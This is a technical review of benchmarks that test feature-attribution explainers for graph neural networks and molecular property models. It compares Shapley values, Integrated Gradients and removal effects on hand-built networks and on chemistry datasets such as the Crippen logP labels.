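In *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, Monti (2024) and four colleagues wrote three types of node classifier with known internal logic and decided in advance which node features should matter in each. They then proved that these are the features that can change the class. When they ran existing explainers on the classifiers, technical details that a user might overlook had surprising effects on the explanations.

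Their labels are binary, since a feature either can change the class or cannot. The two later graph benchmarks that follow the approach of Monti and colleagues, one for edges and one for atoms, also use binary labels. Outside graphs, some researchers instead measure the squared error between an explanation and a known linear or additive model, according to a catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

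### A network that counts votes

Nerini and colleagues built their network to imitate label propagation, an old method for guessing the missing classes in a graph. Each node without a class takes the class that most of its neighbours have, and the procedure repeats until every node has one. In the network, a node starts with the list (1, 0) if it belongs to the first class, (0, 1) if it belongs to the second, and (0, 0) if its class is unknown. One layer carries out one round of voting:

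H = ReLU(Σᵤ Xᵤ W), where W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

score = H₁ − H₂

probability of the first class = σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here Xᵤ is the vector of neighbour u. H₁ is the number of first-class neighbours minus the number of second-class neighbours, H₂ is the reverse, and ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero. The score therefore equals the first difference. When there are more layers, the network divides each node's vector by its length before passing it on, so each neighbour counts once, however large the majority among its own neighbours was.

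To label the edges, Nerini and colleagues define an important subgraph as a set of edges whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or less, when removing only part of the set does not. An edge is relevant if it belongs to at least one important subgraph. Their axiom requires every relevant edge to have a larger absolute attribution than every irrelevant edge. For the two-layer network, they prove that an edge is relevant if it lies on a path that runs from a node of the predicted class to the target through a neighbour that votes for that class.

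### Four neighbours

Suppose a one-layer network classifies a node that has three neighbours of the first class and one of the second. The score is 3 − 1 = 2, and the probability of the first class is 0.881. Removing one supporting edge lowers the score to 1 and the probability to 0.731, which does not change the prediction. Removing two lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5. Any two supporting edges therefore form an important subgraph, so all three supporting edges are labelled 1. The opposing edge is labelled 0 because removing it only strengthens the prediction, so it belongs to no important subgraph.

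The definition handles redundancy well. Removing any one edge in this example leaves the class unchanged, so a benchmark that labeled edges by removing them one at a time would mark all four as irrelevant.

The exact contributions to the score are +1, +1, +1 and −1. Because the score is a sum of votes, the removal effect, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all give these values if the baseline is a node without edges. An explainer that returned them would still violate the axiom, because the opposing edge has the same absolute value as the three supporting edges. AUROC is 0.5 if the edges are ranked by absolute value, since all four tie, but 1 if they are ranked by signed value, since the supporting edges then come first.

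Nerini and colleagues state the axiom in absolute values but do not specify whether the rankings behind their reported scores use absolute or signed values. Two details suggest that they kept the signs. When an explainer returns both positive and negative values, their correction procedure treats an edge as important only if its attribution is above zero. They also plot the false positive rate against cutoffs from −0.04 to 0.04. If they did keep the signs, their experiments test a different requirement from the one in the axiom, and a more sensible one for this network.

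The agreement between the three definitions ends once we explain the probability instead of the score:

| Definition of contribution | Each supporting edge, score | Opposing edge, score | Each supporting edge, probability | Opposing edge, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | +1 | −1 | +0.150 | −0.072 |
| Shapley value | +1 | −1 | +0.184 | −0.171 |
| Integrated Gradients | +1 | −1 | +0.190 | −0.190 |

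The removal effects differ in size because σ flattens as the score grows. Removing a supporter lowers the score from 2 to 1 and the probability from 0.881 to 0.731. Removing the opponent raises the score from 2 to 3 but the probability only to 0.953. For the same network, input and binary labels, the exact removal effects therefore satisfy the axiom on the probability scale, even in absolute values, but violate it on the score scale.

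The weights have an arbitrary scale too. Nerini and colleagues point out that multiplying W by a constant leaves the classification unchanged (the constant has to be positive). If we halve W, the score in the example becomes 1, the contributions become ±0.5, and the removal effects on the probability become 0.109 and −0.087. The binary labels stay at (1, 1, 1, 0), because a score of 0 still corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows every weight in this network can say which edges matter, but has to choose an output scale and a definition of contribution before saying how much they matter.

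### Differences inside each group

The axiom separates relevant edges from irrelevant ones but doesn't specify the order or size of the edges' contributions within either group. In the one-layer network, this loses little information about the relevant edges, since each supporter has one vote. Among the irrelevant edges, it treats an opposing edge, which contributes −1, the same as an edge from a node of unknown class, which contributes 0.

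With two layers, the relevant edges can differ greatly in how much they affect the score. Suppose the target node has two neighbours, a and b, which both vote for the first class. Five first-class nodes send votes to a, and only one sends a vote to b. All eight edges have the label 1. Removing the edge from a to the target takes one vote away from the target, and so does removing the edge from b's only source. Removing the edge from one of a's five sources changes nothing, because the other four keep a in the first class. The Shapley values for the score are 5/6 for the edge from a to the target, 1/2 for each of the two edges on b's side, and 1/30 for each of the edges from a's five sources. An explainer that ranked the edges in the reverse order would still satisfy the axiom.

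The size of the smallest important subgraph, which follows from the definition itself, could serve as a finer label. In a one-layer network with a single supporter and no opponents, removing the only edge changes the class. With ten supporters and no opponents, all ten edges must be removed. Every edge gets the label 1 in both cases, but the size would be 1 in the first and 10 in the second, which would show how close the decision was.

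### Results on random and citation graphs

Nerini and colleagues tested the two-layer network on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, where each pair of nodes was joined with probability 0.005, 0.01 or 0.05. They gave 80% of the nodes a random class, then rewired a third of the edges from these nodes to lead to nodes of the same class. On each graph they explained the predictions for 100 nodes of initially unknown class. They also used three citation networks, Cora, PubMed and OGBN-ArXiv, and filled in the true classes of 80% of the papers.

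Four explainers went through the full comparison. GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients are familiar from the earlier benchmarks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, and Deconvolution sends a signal backwards through the network while suppressing negative values. The team left out SubgraphX because it selects nodes and returns all edges between them, which suits edge labels poorly. The average areas under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC, in percent) on the citation networks were:

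| Network | Corrected? | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | no | 99.1 | 99.5 | 91.3 | 99.4 |
| Cora | yes | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| PubMed | no | 99.1 | 98.8 | 95.3 | 98.9 |
| PubMed | yes | 99.1 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| OGBN-ArXiv | no | 95.3 | 92.1 | 65.7 | 97.5 |
| OGBN-ArXiv | yes | 95.8 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 99.2 |

The team repeatedly saw explainers wrongly credit an edge leading into a neighbour even though the neighbour's own edge to the target was unimportant. The correction lowers the attribution of any such edge. On OGBN-ArXiv, the densest and largest of the three networks, this raised Deconvolution's score from 65.7 to 96.2. Most of the other scores were so close to 100 that they hardly distinguish the explainers.

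Whether this credit is a mistake depends on the definition of contribution. For example, a neighbour may vote against the prediction because two of its sources belong to the opposing class and one to the predicted class. Removing the outvoted source changes nothing, so its edge has the label 0. But with the neighbour's edge to the target held in place, that source's Shapley value is 2/3 of a vote, because it changes the neighbour's vote whenever it joins before at least one of the other two. The correction would push an exact Shapley value towards zero here. None of the four explainers in the table computes Shapley values, so this objection applies only to wider use of the correction and doesn't affect the reported scores.

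A second problem arose on dense random graphs, where LRP and Deconvolution returned values clustered around zero, which the team attributes to numerical underflow. Scaling down the weights brought Deconvolution, after correction, to about the level of Integrated Gradients. The scaling had a large effect on the explainer's score even though it changed neither the labels nor any predicted class.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) use no reference labels in *Measuring What Matters*. They remove edges in descending order of attribution until the prediction changes, and count the removals. They also check how often the output falls faster than it does when edges are removed in random order. This works for any trained network, including one that predicts a number. It tests the order of the edges, but still doesn't provide a true size to compare each attribution with.

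### Fourteen detectors for molecules

*WOMBAT* applies the hand-built approach to real molecules. Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of 14 networks, each detecting one chemical pattern. They chose the patterns from a published collection of 4,860, considering only those without rings because standard graph networks can't in general recognise particular rings. They tested every detector on molecules with its pattern and on more than five million without it, and found no errors.

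The detectors work like logic circuits. A message from one atom to another is the product of three numbers, one for the sender, one for the receiver and one for the bond, so it is zero unless all three are of the right kind. To count neighbours, an atom adds up its messages and subtracts a constant. A detector that needs at least four carbon neighbours subtracts 3 and thus stays at zero until the fourth carbon is present. After the last layer, the network multiplies the entries in each atom's list to get a number pᵢ, which is positive only if atom i meets every condition. The team tried two ways of turning these numbers into one output:

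r₁ = maxᵢ pᵢ

r₂ = 1 − Πᵢ max(0, 1 − pᵢ)

Both are positive if at least one atom meets the conditions. The first has no upper limit, but the second was exactly 0 or 1 for every molecule the team tested.

Every atom that belongs to an occurrence of the pattern has the label 1, including atoms that may be of any element but have to be there. All other atoms have 0. The average AUROC across the 14 detectors was:

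| Explainer | With r₁ | With r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Saliency and Input × Gradient both use the gradient at the molecule itself. With r₂ the output is flat there, so the gradient is zero for every atom and all atoms tie. With r₁ the gradient is informative, but if a molecule contains the pattern twice, it reaches only one of the two occurrences, while the labels mark both. Missing the second occurrence is also why Integrated Gradients does worse with r₁ than with r₂.

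Shapley Value Sampling estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random orders. For the largest pattern with r₂, it ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules. More samples improved its results, so at least part of the shortfall is estimation error. PGExplainer trains a second network to score each edge from the final lists of its two atoms. In most of these detectors, many atoms inside and outside the pattern have final lists of zeros, so PGExplainer can't distinguish them.

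GNNExplainer did little better than chance here, although it scored between 95 and 99 on the citation networks. The benchmarks use different metrics and label different parts, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter. For one molecule, Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings without getting a correct explanation. Building a network by hand removes doubt about what it does, but trained networks may not compute things in a similar way. For this reason, the team warns against using the benchmark as a leaderboard, and recommends it for studying individual failures.

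### What a perfect AUROC establishes

In an appendix, Matuszek and colleagues prove that their labels pass two removal tests. Removing all the marked atoms changes the output from 1 to 0, and keeping only those atoms leaves it at 1. If an explainer has an AUROC of 1, some cutoff on its attributions recovers exactly the marked atoms.

They add that although this guarantees that a cutoff exists, the cutoff is harder to find when the right answer is unknown. Suppose an explainer gives the pattern's atoms 0.3 and all others 0.2 in one molecule, and 0.1 and 0 in another. AUROC is 1 for both molecules, but no single cutoff works for both. A cutoff of 0.25 works for the first but finds nothing in the second, and a cutoff of 0.05 works for the second but marks every atom in the first.

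More than one set of atoms can pass both tests. If a molecule contains two separate copies of a three-atom pattern, the labels mark all six atoms, but one whole copy plus a single atom of the other also passes. Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge this and reject such an explanation as unintuitive. That is reasonable, but it is a judgment about what people want from an explanation and does not come from the weights.

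In another appendix, an explainer misses a relevant atom for a defensible reason. The team used a more conventional type of layer to build a detector for molecules that contain both a fluorine attached to another atom and an oxygen double-bonded to carbon. None of the seven explainers had an average AUROC above 0.79, and only Saliency ever ranked the atoms perfectly, in 3 of 9,999 molecules. The network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, which also stands for an absent atom. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the oxygen no attribution, which is correct for that baseline because setting the oxygen's features to zero changes nothing. The oxygen is still labeled 1 because the rule requires it, and removing the atom together with its bond would change the network's output.

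### Same predictions, different attributions

Even with r₂, Integrated Gradients made errors on one pattern in about 15% of the molecules (173 of 1,137). The detector for this pattern has one circuit for a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours and another for a nitrogen with four. In the molecule the team examined, the fourth carbon is not part of the pattern. The second circuit detects the pattern when that carbon is present and the first does when it is absent, so the output is 1 either way.

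Integrated Gradients, however, passes through states in which every atom is only partly present. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the molecule, the sender, the receiver and the bond each contribute a factor α, so a message is worth α³. The unit that counts four carbons has the value

ReLU(4α³ − 3)

which stays at zero until α is about 0.91. Beyond that point, a little more of the fourth carbon raises the unit, and near α = 0.98 this passes through the later layers to the output. The fourth carbon ends up with a higher attribution than two of the atoms that belong to the pattern.

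Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to design a network that would mislead Integrated Gradients. The original network detects a three-atom pattern, a carbon with one hydrogen, a double-bonded oxygen and one further neighbour, using a single layer. The new one has six layers, four of which only pass signals along, provided the atom has a neighbour. This is always true in molecules of more than one atom, so both networks make the same predictions. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules tested with the original network but in only 7.6% with the new one, although its average AUROC on the new one was still 0.97.

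Two small functions show how this can happen. Let x₁ and x₂ be 0 or 1, and compare

f = x₁ and g = x₁ + x₁x₂(1 − x₂)

The last term of g is zero whenever x₂ is 0 or 1, so the functions agree on all four possible inputs. At (1, 1), the removal effects and the Shapley values are (1, 0) for both functions, because both methods use only the outputs at those four inputs. Integrated Gradients also uses points between them, where the functions differ, and returns (1, 0) for f and (7/6, −1/6) for g.

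The binary labels are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in both functions, just as the two molecular detectors share one set of labels. A benchmark that used Integrated Gradients as its continuous reference would need separate labels for each network, and the second set would credit atoms that can never change the output. With Shapley values computed by removing whole atoms, one set should be enough, as long as the two networks also give the same outputs for the fragments that remain.

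## Molecules whose activity is a sum over atoms

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can assign different contributions to the atoms in a chemical pattern because the output changes only when those atoms are present together. If each atom adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of the rest of the molecule, there is no joint effect to divide, and the definitions of contribution agree. Designers can then specify how much each atom matters, whereas the labels in B-XAIC and *WOMBAT* show only whether it does. *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models* (Matveieva and Polishchuk, 2021) introduces six datasets, three of which have activities that are sums over atoms. QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) modelling predicts a molecule's properties from its structure.

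Let v(S) be the activity when only the atoms in the set S are present, and let wᵢ be the amount that atom i adds:

v(S) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the atoms i in S

Adding atom i to any set that lacks it then changes the activity by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = wᵢ

The right-hand side doesn't depend on S, so the order in which the atoms join doesn't matter. The removal effect is wᵢ, and so is the Shapley value, because it averages terms that all equal wᵢ. Integrated Gradients also gives wᵢ, because the gradient is constant along the path.

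All this assumes that an absent atom adds zero. Suppose the activity is the number of nitrogen atoms minus the number of oxygen atoms. Deleting a nitrogen or replacing it with carbon lowers the activity by 1, but replacing it with oxygen lowers it by 2. The nitrogen's label of 1 is therefore correct for an explainer that deletes atoms, but not for one that tries other elements in their place.

### Six rules and their labels

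Matveieva and Polishchuk took molecules from ChEMBL, which B-XAIC also uses, and computed an activity for each. All atoms not in the table have the label 0.

| Task | Activity | Training / test molecules | Labels | Sum of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | number of nitrogens | 6,995 / 2,999 | nitrogen 1 | the activity |
| N − O | nitrogens minus oxygens | 6,893 / 2,969 | nitrogen +1, oxygen −1 | the activity |
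| N + O | half the number of nitrogens and oxygens, which occur in equal numbers | 7,000 / 3,000 | nitrogen 0.5, oxygen 0.5 | the activity |
| Amide count | number of amide groups | 7,000 / 3,001 | each amide atom 1 | 3 per separate amide |
| Amide yes/no | at least one amide group | 6,998 / 3,000 | each amide atom 1 | 3 per separate amide |
| Pharmacophore | a hydrogen-bond donor and an acceptor 9–10 Å apart | 7,000 / 3,000 | the two atoms 1 | 2 if active |

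An amide group here is a nitrogen bonded to a carbon that has a double bond to an oxygen. The count of amides is a sum over groups, not over atoms. Each of the three atoms is labelled with its removal effect, which is 1 because losing any one of them lowers the count by 1. Shapley values would instead give each atom a label of 1/3. A rank correlation gives the same result with either set of labels, but root-mean-square error does not.

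Removing an atom labelled 1 doesn't always lower the activity by 1. In a urea, two nitrogens share one carbon and one oxygen, so the amide pattern fits twice. If the count includes both fits, removing the shared carbon lowers the activity by 2, although its label is still 1.

The pharmacophore task is closest to real drug discovery, where activity often depends on distant atoms and the shape of the molecule. The team computed up to 25 three-dimensional shapes for each molecule and called it active if a particular pair of atoms was the right distance apart in at least one of them. They left out molecules with several such pairs. Removing either atom makes the molecule inactive, so each atom is again labelled 1. Matveieva and Polishchuk note that a different labelling is reasonable for explainers whose attributions must add up to the change in output. An equal division would give each atom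 0.5.

To limit shortcuts, Matveieva and Polishchuk sampled the regression datasets several times and kept the versions in which the counted atoms were least correlated with other elements. They also made about 300,000 variants of each test set's molecules by exchanging groups of up to three atoms. The most accurate regression models did almost as well on the variants as on the original molecules, which makes a simple shortcut unlikely. As they acknowledge, this result doesn't rule out correlations with more complex patterns.

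### Models, explainer and scores

Most of the models were trained on fingerprints, lists that record which small fragments a molecule contains or how often each occurs. These models used random forests, gradient boosting, support vector machines and partial least squares, a form of linear regression. A two-layer graph network worked on the molecules directly.

The team used the same explainer for all of them. It scores each atom by the change in the model's prediction when that atom is removed. For the two yes/no tasks, this is the change in the predicted probability that the molecule is active. The team explained predictions on training molecules, where prediction errors are smaller.

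They scored the attributions with AUROC, root-mean-square error and top-n. For a molecule with n positively labelled atoms, top-n is the share of those atoms that are among the n with the highest attributions, pooled over all molecules. For N − O they computed AUROC once with only the nitrogens marked as relevant and once with only the oxygens, and added a bottom-n score for the oxygens. This separates positive from negative contributions, but each of these scores still uses yes/no labels.

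On the nitrogen count, models with a test-set R² above 0.81 (1 is a perfect prediction) had an average AUROC above 0.9. The graph network reached an R² of 0.97, an AUROC of 0.99 and a top-n of 0.89. A random forest with an R² of only 0.82 had a slightly better top-n, 0.92. The gap in top-n was much wider on N − O, where the graph network reached 0.62, while partial least squares and gradient boosting with fingerprints of atom pairs reached 1.0 and 0.95. All three models had an R² of 0.96 or 0.97 on this task.

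Matveieva and Polishchuk examined 100 molecules for errors in the graph network's explanations. Atoms next to a nitrogen or oxygen, such as the carbon of a carbonyl group, often had high attributions, as did some ring carbons far from any nitrogen. They suggest that either the removal method suits graph networks poorly, or these networks learn complicated patterns that are correlated with the simple ones.

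Root-mean-square error added little on N and N − O, where it agreed with top-n. The team regards it as less important than the order of the atoms, since the exact contributions are unknown in real applications. It was more informative on the yes/no tasks. With the pharmacophore, the error generally grew as models became less accurate, but the graph network was an outlier. Its predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so a small change to a molecule could change the prediction greatly and produce a very large attribution.

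The amide yes/no task shows a loss of size that AUROC can miss. Every model had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.93, but the explanations were worse for molecules with more amides. The table gives AUROC followed by root-mean-square error.

| Amides in the molecule | Gradient boosting, atom-centred fragments | Gradient boosting, atom pairs | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.12 | 0.96 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.22 |
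| 2 | 0.94 / 0.40 | 0.77 / 0.42 | 0.81 / 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.87 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.53 / 0.57 |

With four amides, AUROC ranges from nearly random to fairly good, but the error is the same for all three models. In a molecule of 36 atoms, 12 of them in amides, an explainer that returned 0 for every atom would have an error of √(12/36) = 0.58. The errors are probably equal because all three models' attributions have shrunk almost to zero. In the first model, the tiny values that remain are still mostly in the right order.

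When a molecule has two separate amides, either one is enough to make it active, so removing any one of their atoms has no effect. An explainer that removes atoms is therefore correct to give each of these atoms a score of 0. Matveieva and Polishchuk count this as a weakness of such explainers, but in these molecules the atoms' label of 1 no longer follows from the definition that justified it.

### When nitrogen and oxygen always come in equal numbers

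The third dataset contains a deliberate trap. Every molecule has as many oxygens as nitrogens. If there are k of each, the activity is (k + k)/2 = k. Now take a model that computes

a · N + (1 − a) · O

where N and O are the two counts. It predicts a · k + (1 − a) · k = k, which is correct for every a. A model with a = 1 uses only nitrogen and makes no mistakes on these data. Its correct attributions are 1 for each nitrogen and 0 for each oxygen, but the labels are 0.5 and 0.5.

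Suppose a molecule has 26 atoms, three of them nitrogen and three oxygen, and the explainer returns exactly what the model computes. Marking both elements as relevant gives these scores:

| a | Attribution of each nitrogen / oxygen | Prediction | AUROC | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
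| 2 | 2 / −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

The difference is not visible with binary labels as long as both elements get some positive credit. It is visible with numerical labels, but there it counts as an error by the explainer, even though the explainer is right about all four models.

Among the trained models, partial least squares, support vector machines and the graph network mostly gave nitrogen and oxygen similar contributions. Random forests and gradient boosting tended to favour one of them, possibly because each split in a decision tree uses a single feature. Gradient boosting on counts of atom-centred fragments was among the most extreme cases. Its AUROC was 1.0 and its top-n score was 0.98 when both elements were marked as relevant. Both scores were 1.0 when only oxygen was marked, but AUROC was 0.87 and top-n was 0.0 when only nitrogen was marked.

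Those last two numbers are compatible because the nitrogens ranked below the oxygens but above nearly all the other atoms. In the 26-atom molecule, each nitrogen would outrank 20 of the 23 non-nitrogen atoms, giving an AUROC of 20/23, or 0.87, but the top three atoms would all be oxygens.

An explainer that removes atoms also tests the model on combinations of atoms that never occur in the training data. Removing one nitrogen from a molecule with three nitrogens and three oxygens leaves two nitrogens and three oxygens. The label for this molecule is 2.5, but a model that uses only nitrogen predicts 2 and one that uses only oxygen predicts 3. Adding molecules with unequal counts to the training data would fix a at 0.5 for any model that learned the enlarged dataset perfectly, and the labels would then be correct for both the model and the data.

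Matveieva and Polishchuk think correlated features should ideally get comparable contributions, since otherwise a chemist may overlook one of them. That suits someone studying the chemistry, but someone checking a particular model would not see that the model does not use oxygen.

The same problem arises by accident in datasets with yes/no labels. In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, Sundar and Colwell (2020) labelled molecules active if they contained three chosen fragments, for instance a benzene ring, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group. Many of their models predicted activity very well, but the explanations often missed the benzene and highlighted ethers, which weren't part of the rule but were common in molecules with benzene and alkynes. When Sundar and Colwell added inactive molecules that contained only some of the required fragments, the explanations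 missed fewer relevant atoms but still highlighted many irrelevant ones.

### Crippen's values for logP

Counting nitrogens is an artificial task, but chemists have long estimated one useful property by adding up atoms. LogP is the logarithm of the ratio in which a substance divides itself between octanol, an oily liquid, and water. A high value means that the substance prefers the oil. The Crippen model, which Wildman and Crippen published in 1999, estimates it as

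logP = Σ nᵢaᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of atoms of type i and aᵢ is the contribution of that type. Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023), in *Do machines dream of atoms?*, explain that there are about 100 types, which depend on an atom's element and its immediate neighbours. The contributions come from fitting the formula to measured logP values. When researchers use them as labels, they add each hydrogen's contribution to the atom it is attached to.

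These values are exact for the formula but only estimates for the substance. Unlike the nitrogen labels, they can change when another atom is removed, because an atom's type depends on its neighbours. Suppose a carbon contributes 0.2 next to an oxygen and 0.5 otherwise, and the oxygen contributes −0.7. Together they contribute −0.5. Without the oxygen, the carbon contributes 0.5, so the oxygen's removal effect is −1.0, not −0.7. The values add up to the total, but an atom's effect again depends on the order in which the atoms are added.

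In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues used Crippen's values as labels for a regression task in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*. They took 1,127 compounds from Delaney's solubility dataset and used four fifths of them for training. They used Kendall's tau for this task and AUROC for their yes/no tasks. The best average tau was only 0.37, according to Rasmussen and colleagues.

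Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues thought it unlikely that their networks predicted logP without using Crippen's rules, because the networks were highly accurate. The nitrogen-and-oxygen dataset shows that accuracy alone can't establish which rules a network uses.

Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, repeated the task with the original code and a few changes to the training. The explainer CAM had an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 for finding benzene rings, but a Pearson correlation of only about 0.22 to 0.28 with Crippen's values. The two scales aren't comparable, since random attributions had an AUROC of 0.61 and a correlation of −0.09, but CAM was much further from a perfect score on logP.

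Henderson and colleagues blame the design of the task, because the networks learned to predict measured solubility in water while the labels describe logP. Solubility is related to logP but also depends on other things, so a correct explanation of a solubility prediction need not match the logP values.

The objection is sound if the account is right, but CAM's positive average correlation fits the account badly. Oily substances dissolve poorly in water, and *MolLedger* (Ji, 2026) found a correlation of −0.83 between measured solubility and the sum of Crippen's values in 857 training molecules from Delaney's data. Correct attributions for solubility should therefore tend to have the opposite sign to the labels, which would make their average correlation negative. The code may reverse a sign somewhere, or the networks may in fact have learned computed logP, which is the task Sanchez-Lengeling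 and colleagues describe.

### Training on the formula itself

Henderson and colleagues proposed a cleaner test, in which models learn Crippen's logP and researchers compare the explanations with the values used to compute it. Rasmussen and colleagues ran this test by training a random forest on the fingerprints of 150,000 molecules and testing it on 5,000 others. They scored the explanations by overlap, which scales the lists of attributions and labels to length 1 and takes their dot product. The overlap is 1 if the lists are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

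The average overlap was 0.54. Giving every atom an equal share of the predicted logP would have scored 0.32, so the explanations contained some information about the atoms, but not much. Here, a mismatch between target and labels can't be why the overlap wasn't higher.

Part of the shortfall arose because the explainer scores an atom by removing every fingerprint fragment that contains it. For one carbon, this removed ten fragments, covering a large piece of the molecule. To account for this, Rasmussen and colleagues made new labels by summing Crippen's values over all the atoms in the removed fragments. The overlap rose from 0.66 to 0.99 in one molecule, and the average rose to 0.75. The new labels better describe what the explainer measures, but they are also easier to match. The equal-shares baseline rose from 0.32 to 0.61, which cut the explainer's lead from 0.22 to 0.14.

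A graph network predicted logP more accurately, with an error of 0.16 instead of 0.75, but its average overlap with the original labels was lower, at 0.47. In one molecule, deleting a chlorine atom raised the predicted logP by 0.53, so the explainer gave chlorine a negative contribution, although Crippen's value is positive. Replacing the chlorine with hydrogen instead lowered the prediction by 0.68, close to the formula's drop of 0.65, which suggests that the network's estimate of chlorine's effect was approximately correct and the mistake was in the explanation.

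The cause was that the carbon next to the chlorine kept its old input features after the deletion, which wrongly listed three heavy neighbours and no hydrogen. When the team trained a network without these features, deletion and replacement gave the same answer for chlorine, but the average overlap fell slightly to 0.45. The outdated features therefore explain some striking errors but not the generally modest scores. They may also have affected the graph network of Matveieva and Polishchuk, whose deletion method Rasmussen and colleagues had adopted.

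The team could distinguish the network's error from the explainer's because both the formula and the network gave a change in units of logP. They could not have done this with a binary label. Their overlap score, like Kendall's tau and Pearson's correlation, ignores these units.

### Why a measurement has no atom values

A laboratory measures one number for a whole molecule. If a molecule has 30 atoms and a measured value of 2, infinitely many lists of 30 numbers add up to 2. A chemist usually can't remove one atom and measure the rest, because the remainder isn't a stable substance. A chemist can replace one group of atoms with another and measure both molecules, but this gives the difference between the two groups, not a value for each atom.

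For such data, researchers often use yes/no checks on the explanation even when the target is a number. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (Lopes Almeida and Pöhner, 2026) trained networks on measured activity against two enzymes and checked whether the fragment with the highest attribution contained a chemical feature known to matter for binding. With Integrated Gradients, it did so 1.5 times as often as expected by chance for one enzyme and 3.2 times as often for the other. The larger figure comes from a test set of only 25 molecules, on which every model had a larger squared error than a constant prediction.

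Ji's model, MolLedger, makes the missing information explicit. It is a graph network that gives every atom a score and returns the sum of the scores as its prediction. An atom's score can depend on the entire molecule. Ji proves that, for any property f and any positive weights u, such a network can produce the scores

sᵢ = uᵢ · f / Σ uⱼ

where the sum runs over all atoms of the molecule. If the property is 6 and there are three atoms, equal weights give (2, 2, 2) and weights of 1, 2 and 3 give (1, 2, 3). Both networks predict 6, and they agree on every other molecule too. Additional molecules could settle the division between nitrogen and oxygen in the simple formula, but no amount of data can choose between these two networks.

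Ji therefore adds a preference to the training. The network predicts properties that determine how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, and its scores should follow a chemical quantity that is known for each atom, called the anchor. For several properties the anchor is Crippen's value. The quantity that training minimises is

(y − ŷ)² / σ² + 2λ(1 − r)

where y is the measurement, ŷ the prediction, σ² the variance of the measurements, r the correlation between the atom scores and the anchor, and λ the strength of the preference. If the property falls as the anchor rises, r changes sign.

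Even a perfect correlation leaves one number open. With n atoms, anchor values aᵢ and their average ā, the scores must then have the form

sᵢ = y/n + γ(aᵢ − ā)

for some positive γ. Take three atoms with anchors 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 and a property of 1.2. With γ = 0.5 the scores are (0.55, 0.45, 0.2), and with γ = 2 they are (1.0, 0.6, −0.4). Both lists add up to 1.2 and correlate perfectly with the anchor. The anchor settles the order of the atoms and the relative distances between them, but not the sizes, and not even whether the third atom raises or lowers the property.

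The anchors also suit some properties better than others. The sum of Crippen's values correlates at 0.50 with measured logD, a version of logP that accounts for electric charge, but at only 0.12 with the rate at which human liver cells break a drug down. Ji found that only logD came close to being a sum over atoms. For the other properties, replacing one group in a molecule also changed the scores of atoms in the unchanged part.

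Anchoring brought the scores closer to some atom properties that Ji had kept out of the training, such as whether an atom can accept a hydrogen bond. This check isn't fully independent, because the anchor in that case was polar surface area, which comes from much the same atoms. In another case, anchoring made the scores worse. One molecule had a flexible chain ending in an amino group, which liver enzymes can attack, so the chain should speed up the molecule's breakdown. The network gave every atom of the chain a positive score without an anchor, but gave the amino group a negative score when Crippen's values were the anchor.

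## Known formulas with interacting or correlated inputs

The full formula behind a task does not always determine how much each input contributes. When the formula adds up a separate contribution from each atom, there is no shared effect to divide. In many other formulas the inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of another. Inputs can also be correlated, so one carries information about another. In either case, several sets of labels can fit the same formula.

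### Dividing the credit for "and" and "or"

Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The rules "a and b" and "a or b" both output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so each has a change of 1 to explain.

| Rule | Removal effects of a, b | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", written as ab | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| "a and b", written as a²b | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
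| "a or b", written as a + b − ab | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Shapley values add up to the output, but they are the same for both rules, so a reader who sees (1/2, 1/2) can't tell whether the answer needs both inputs or only one. Removal effects distinguish the rules, but they add up to 2 when both inputs are needed and 0 when one is enough.

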